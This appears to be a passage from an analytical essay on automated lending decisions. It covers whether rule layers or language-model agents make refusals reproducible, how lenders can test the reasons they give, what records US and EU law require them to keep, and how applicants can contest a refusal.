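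Earnest's case supports the claim better. The Massachusetts Attorney General alleged, among other unfair practices under state consumer law, that some applicants in similar financial circumstances got different outcomes. But this happened because human underwriters could override the model's recommendations without a written policy on when to do so. In its announcement, the Attorney General's Office criticised "arbitrary human-based loan assessments". The settlement requires controls on such overrides and records of each decision, but it doesn't require identical outcomes. The demand for consistency is strongest for public authorities, which have to treat like cases alike.

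Even where the law requires consistency, a lender can achieve it with a stored scoring model or a deterministic language model instead of a rule layer.

A rule layer doesn't guarantee consistent decisions either if a language model supplies the facts. In MightyBot's design, the model still extracts the income from the pay slip. If it reads $3,400 on one run and $2,400 on another, the same application passes the 43% rule once and fails it once, even though the rule hasn't changed. The article says that constraining the model's output "minimizes variance", not that it eliminates it. The firm's product page advertises "Deterministic enforcement. 99%+ accuracy." If that accuracy is measured per application, a lender with 100,000 applications a year could get as many as 1,000 wrong.

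Fixed rules can also treat similar people very differently. Under the 43% rule, an applicant with a monthly income of $3,400 passes with debt payments of $1,460 a month but is declined with payments of $1,465. Pairs like this are common, unlike identical applications, which are rarely seen outside software tests. A learned score has the same problem at its cut-off, so this isn't an argument for using a model instead. But determinism alone can't ensure that similar borrowers are treated similarly, which the firm says the law requires.

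The article adds that a company can't explain a decision it can't reproduce. Human underwriters are a counterexample, since nobody can rerun their decisions and the law still accepts their reasons. Reproducing a decision doesn't necessarily explain it either, since the BOSCO program could return the same red flag every time without telling the applicant why.

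## Testing the reasons, keeping the record and answering a challenge

The lender can test whether card balances and late payments led to the refusal before it gives those reasons to the applicant who asked for $10,000. It may have to repeat the tests later, because the applicant can object and someone must then work out whether the refusal was wrong. It can repeat them only if it has kept the right records.

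### Four checks

No law sets pass marks for checking stated reasons, so a lender has to choose its own. These would be reasonable:

| Check | Method | Pass mark | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rerun stored cases | Run 300 past cases again from the records | Same decision and reasons in all 300 | The records lack something the first run used |
| Change a stated factor | Give the factors in the letter acceptable values | The decision changes | The letter names too few factors |
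| Change an unstated factor | Alter a fact the letter doesn't mention | Decisions change no more often than in plain reruns | Nobody thought of testing the factor that mattered |
| Compare near-identical applicants | Explain pairs who differ slightly in one fact | Same reasons in 95% of pairs, and a good explanation for the rest | Two factors are almost tied and swap places |

If 1% of a lender's cases would come out differently on a second run, the chance of seeing no mismatch in 300 independent reruns is 0.99^300, or about 5%. A lender that finds none can therefore say with 95% confidence that its mismatch rate is below about 1%. A single mismatch raises that limit to about 1.6%. Even at a rate of 1%, a lender with 100,000 applications a year would have 1,000 decisions it couldn't reproduce. The 300 cases must be different files drawn at random, since running one file 300 times tests only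 that file.

Rerunning a decision may not reproduce it if the credit bureau has updated its report or the provider has retired the model. A fixed rule easily reproduces the decision if the rerun starts from the stored facts, and so does a stored scoring model. Neither helps if the rerun starts from the pay slips, because the language model has to read them again and may read them differently.

Changing a stated factor tests whether the reason is true. On the points scorecard, the lender can raise the applicant's factors one after another to the average among people just above the cut-off of 620:

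| Factors raised | Score | Result |
|---|---|---|
| None | 490 | Denial |
| Card use | 545 | Denial |
| Card use and late payments | 575 | Denial |
| Those two and job tenure | 600 | Denial |
| All four, including debt payments | 620 | Approval |

The applicant would still have been 45 points short without the deductions for card use and late payments, so those two factors don't account for the refusal. Job tenure is hard to leave out of the letter because it lowered the score by 25 points, nearly as much as the 30 points for late payments.

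The result depends on the replacement values. If the lender uses the averages for all applicants, the same two changes raise the score to 635, and a letter with two reasons passes. The lender should therefore set the values before it runs the test. Requiring the changes to alter the decision is also a demanding standard for a model with hundreds of inputs, and even the best tools seldom met it in Blattner and Spiess's tests.

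The problem is worse if changing the stated factor makes almost no difference, as with the language model's "short time in current job", because the reason is then false.

If a rule about a single fact refused the loan, the lender can see from that rule what the applicant would have to change. The lender still has to run the remaining rules, because the applicant could fix that problem and then fail another rule. A rule that only compares the score with 620 doesn't help the lender work out what the applicant would have to change.

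Changing a factor that the letter doesn't mention shows whether the letter left out a reason. In 300 pairs of files, a preference as large as the 3.7 percentage points that Arcuschin and colleagues found for minority religions would produce about 11 extra approvals. If the model always gives the same decision for the same file, every changed decision comes from the edit. Otherwise, some decisions would change even without the edit, and the lender has to allow for these. The lender also needs a neutral edit for comparison, such as swapping one common first name for a similar one, because rewording alone can change a language model's decision.

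Testing one trait at a time can miss discrimination. Huang and Grote (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, describe a job applicant who would still have been rejected if white, and also if male, but not if both white and male. Five such traits can be tested, alone or together, in 31 combinations.

A rule layer helps most with this check. If the rules use only income and debts, a first name can't affect their result, and the lender can prove this by showing the code. But the language model that extracts the income may still receive the name, so the lender has to test the extraction separately.

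Near-identical applicants should usually get the same reasons, but a difference doesn't always mean that one letter is wrong. Suppose the lender names the two largest shortfalls, and a second applicant differs from the first only in having six fewer points for job tenure. The second applicant's job tenure shortfall is therefore 31 points, enough to replace late payments in the letter. Both letters are accurate, and the lender could avoid the difference by also naming every factor within a few points of the last one listed. A difference is a fault if it comes from random sampling in the explanation software, or from two employees choosing different items from a menu. A fixed rule gives the same reason to everyone it refuses, although people just on either side of its threshold may get quite different letters.

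None of these checks will catch a misread pay slip if they start from the extracted figures, so the lender has to check those figures separately.

### What to keep

To reconstruct an agent's decision, the lender needs more than the application and the letter.

| Record | What it can settle |
|---|---|
| The inputs, including the credit report as it stood that day | Whether the applicant earned $3,400 or $2,400 |
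| The versions and settings of every model, and the version of every rule | Which model produced the 490, and which cut-off applied |
| The prompts, including the policy text the model received | What the model was told to consider |
| Tool results, retrieved past cases and the agent's stored notes | What else the model had in front of it |
| Each handoff between agents | Where a fact was lost or changed |
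| The reasons sent, and the test results behind them | Whether the lender had grounds for its letter |
| Any human's part | Whether someone really reviewed the case |

Darapaneni and colleagues call the chain from source data to action "decision–action lineage" and record each handoff in its own entry. In Han's loan pipeline, the risk agent could leave a source of income out of its summary. The entry for that handoff would then show that the decider never received it.

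The human's part in a decision is easy to record badly. IAPP's *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss* warns that companies point to an organisational chart as proof of oversight. It recommends recording the named reviewer, what that person may decide, what triggers an intervention and to whom a case goes next. In an October 2026 comment on Colorado's draft rules for automated decisions, graduate student Kerry Thornhill asked for records, made at the time of the review, that show what the reviewer considered, according to Contestability's *Making review rights usable*. Unlike a time-stamped signature, a note that the underwriter opened the pay slips and corrected the income would show this.

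### How long to keep it

US lenders must keep records for 25 months after notifying the applicant, or generally 12 months for business credit, according to the CFPB's *§ 1002.12 Record retention*. The duty covers the application, any other written or recorded information used to evaluate it, the notice, the stated reasons and any written complaint that the lender broke the law. A lender that knows it is under investigation or receives notice of a lawsuit must keep the records until the matter ends.

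A memo that one agent writes and another uses to decide an application seems to be recorded information of this kind. The regulation doesn't mention prompts or model versions. A lender could argue that these are its tools rather than information about the application, though a prompt that contains the lending policy is harder to exclude. If the lender's checks on its reasons count as "self-tests" under the regulation, the lender must also keep records of their method, results and any corrective action for 25 months.

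The CFPB's *Comment for 1002.12* relaxes the record-keeping duty for some computerised decisions. A lender that enters items from a written application into a system, and decides "mechanically" on those items alone, may keep only those items. A scorecard or a set of rules could qualify, but an agent that also reads bank statements probably couldn't. A lender that uses this exception may lose the evidence of its own mistakes, because if someone enters the wrong income, the lender may have no record of the correct figure.

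The EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically, but the European Commission's *Article 12* lists minimum contents only for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces at a distance. These include the start and end of each use and the people who verified the result. For other high-risk systems, including credit scoring, the Act describes what the logs are for, such as spotting risks and monitoring the system in use. The appliedAI Institute's *Record keeping* confirms that the Act doesn't specify which data these logs should contain.

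Three different periods apply:

- The provider must keep the logs it controls for at least six months, under Mishcon de Reya's *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs*, an online copy of that article.
- The deployer has the same minimum for the logs it controls. The European Commission's *Article 26* adds that financial institutions subject to EU rules on internal governance must keep the logs with the documentation those rules require.
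- The provider must keep the technical documentation for ten years after the system goes on the market or into service, under Mishcon de Reya's *Article 18 Documentation Keeping*.

The logging requirement for credit scoring starts on 2 December 2027, according to *Article 12* on artificialintelligenceact.eu. Six months is a short time to keep logs when a dispute can last years, as it did for CK, the Austrian phone customer.

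### Does anyone have to replay a decision?

Neither Regulation B nor the AI Act requires a lender to rerun a past decision and get the same result. The closest provision in US law is a comment that lets a lender discard paper copies if its computer can regenerate "all pertinent information" in time. Regenerating that information means printing the notice again, which doesn't require the model that made the decision.

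In May 2026 the European standards body CEN put out for comment a draft technical standard that interprets the EU's logging duty. The draft, *AI trustworthiness framework*, defines traceability as being able to reconstruct "a sufficient account of how the system was functioning". The account must let an authority or the provider verify that the system matched the version on the market and stayed within its intended purpose. A good log can meet that test even if the model gives different answers to the same input. Where harm could be irreversible, the draft would require logs to be kept longer, until someone can identify the harm and its cause. The text may still change.

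Authorities can demand more in a particular case. Under the AI omnibus, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the European Commission's AI Office can order companies under its supervision to explain their systems and keep any data and documents the office considers necessary. Such an order preserves evidence but can't make a hosted language model deterministic.

The lender can reduce its need for replay by running the checks when it makes the decision and storing the results with the letter. Two years later, it can show that lower card balances would have made a refusal much less likely, even if the provider has since withdrawn the model. But the stored results cover only what the lender tested at the time. If the applicant suspects that a payment to a pawn shop counted against them, and the lender didn't test that, it needs the original model to find out.

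### What an odd explanation proves

Suppose the applicant learns that the model would have been more likely to approve a larger loan. *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* (Freiesleben, Meding and König, 2026) argues that this apparent mistake isn't enough to get the refusal reversed.

A real example comes from a decision tree trained on German credit data. It refused an applicant who wanted to borrow 1,344 but would have approved the same person for 1,382. LIME, which fits a straight line to the model's results for slightly altered applications, also showed that a larger loan counted in this applicant's favour.

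Their theorem on LIME establishes what such a conflict proves. Suppose that a larger loan never really improves the chance of repayment, but the LIME line rises with the loan amount. If the line fits the model well enough, the model's estimate must be wrong for at least one possible application close to this one. "Well enough" means that

average of (line − model)² < variance of (w × loan amount)

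where w is the slope of the line for the loan amount, and both sides are calculated over the altered applications.

The proof supposes that the model is right about everyone nearby, in which case its estimates never rise with the loan amount. The never-rising curve closest to a rising line is flat, and the average squared gap between them equals the variance on the right. The average squared gap between the line and the model would therefore be at least that variance. If it is smaller, the model must be wrong about someone nearby. The theorem also assumes that LIME varies the inputs independently and stays within a set distance of the applicant.

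This doesn't show that the model was wrong about the applicant. The decision may be right even where an estimate is wrong. Freiesleben and colleagues give an example in which each person's true chance of repayment equals a single trait between 0 and 1, and the lender approves anyone above 50%. When the trait is above 0.5, the model's estimates wrongly fall as the trait rises.

| Trait | True chance of repayment | Model's estimate | Correct decision | Model's decision |
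|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | 55% | 90% | Approve | Approve |
| 0.60 | 60% | 80% | Approve | Approve |
| 0.65 | 65% | 70% | Approve | Approve |

For the person at 0.60, LIME accurately shows that the model has the direction wrong, but the model still decides correctly for that person and everyone within 0.1 of them.

The person in this example got the loan, but someone who is refused can face the same problem. With the same model, a person at 0.20 is refused and a very similar person just above 0.25 is approved. If such similar people should get the same decision, the approval is the wrong one, because neither person has even a 30% chance of repaying. The inconsistency therefore gives the lender grounds to refuse the second person but doesn't justify approving the first.

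The applicant may also be wrong about what is odd. Very high incomes sometimes come from unstable self-employment, and a lender can have good reason to treat a 17-year-old differently from an otherwise identical 18-year-old.

Still, an odd explanation can be a useful warning. The German decision tree classified 68% of the people in the test data correctly, while approving everyone would have been correct for 70%. It refused 26% of the good borrowers, while a much smaller tree refused 7%. The applicant who was refused 1,344 had good reason to want the case reviewed, even without proof that the refusal was wrong.

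### Getting a review and winning it

Huang and Grote separate evidence that should trigger a review from evidence that should overturn the decision. They count a decision as contestable if the person can meet the lower standard, the one for a review, by showing a serious possibility of error. The odd result about loan size could meet that standard. Freiesleben and colleagues ask what should overturn a decision, so the two papers disagree less than their conclusions suggest.

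They do differ on discrimination. Huang and Grote think that a counterfactual such as "if you had been white, you would have been offered an interview" can be enough to demand that a decision be revoked. Freiesleben and colleagues consider only whether the decision was mistaken about the facts, and deliberately leave out ethical objections. A refusal could rest on an accurate prediction and still be illegal, so their finding that common explanations can't overturn a decision doesn't extend to discrimination.

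For factual mistakes, they identify three kinds of evidence that can justify a reversal.

The first is a wrong fact about the person. If the applicant proves an income of $3,400 and the model approves the corrected file, the lender can defend the refusal only by doubting its own model. Huang and Grote point out that a counterfactual reveals such an error only if it happens to mention the wrong fact. They recommend showing people their record, asking them to confirm it and rerunning the case after any correction. This may be the most useful safeguard for AI agents that read documents.

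A relevant fact that the system never considered can also overturn a decision. Huang and Grote describe a vegan whom a medical model rates as likely to develop chronic fatigue, presumably because vegan diets tend to contain less iron. He has thalassemia, a condition in which people tend to have too much iron, so the pattern doesn't fit him. Freiesleben and colleagues prove that extra information can't increase the expected number of wrong decisions, averaged over everyone, if the lender makes the best possible use of it. But applicants choose what to submit and will leave out facts that hurt them, so a lender has some reason to be sceptical.

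The last kind of evidence is disagreement among equally good models. Suppose a lender could just as well have used any of 100 models, of which 60 refuse the applicant and 40 approve. Whichever decision is correct, at least 40 of the models are wrong, so a model picked at random has at least a 40% chance of being wrong about this person. This is a strong reason to look more closely at the decision, but it doesn't show which decision was correct. Collecting this evidence also requires the lender to train many models it will never use.

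The applicant can't collect most of this evidence alone. Both papers suggest letting people ask the model a limited number of what-if questions. Huang and Grote add that this would make it harder for a company to pick only the explanations that suit it. They also recommend case workers who help people decide what to ask. The limit is needed because enough answers could let someone copy the model or infer private data. With a language model whose answers vary, each question might have to be run 30 times.

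Freiesleben and colleagues believe the GDPR's right to contest a decision arguably already entitles people to all this. The CJEU has so far required much less.

### Challenging a rule

A rule about facts makes it much easier to win a challenge over a wrong fact. Suppose the letter says, "Your debt payments are 54% of your income of $2,400, and our limit is 43%." An applicant who pays $1,300 toward debts but earns $3,400 can calculate that the correct figure is 38% and send in a pay slip. They don't need access to a model, and the lender has little left to dispute. Thornhill's comment includes a similar example, in which a job applicant had four recorded months of experience and the employer required twelve. The applicant can dispute the four months, the way the employer applied the requirement, or the conclusion it drew.

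A stored scoring model can settle a challenge as clearly as a rule can, but the applicant has to rely on the lender to rerun it. If a language model's output varies, the result may be unclear. For example, if correcting the applicant's income reduces refusals from 29 runs in 30 to 12, it is uncertain whether the challenge has succeeded. This is an argument for requiring a definite answer after a successful correction, which a rule, a repeatable model or a person could give.

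Rules make other challenges harder. An applicant may fail the 43% rule by a few dollars a month when 45% might have been just as reasonable a limit, but there is no set of rival models whose results could be compared to show how arbitrary the refusal was. The rule also takes no account of facts its drafters left out. If the applicant can show that a $200 monthly payment ends next month, the application still fails on the current figures, and the evidence can help only if a reviewer is allowed to set the rule aside.
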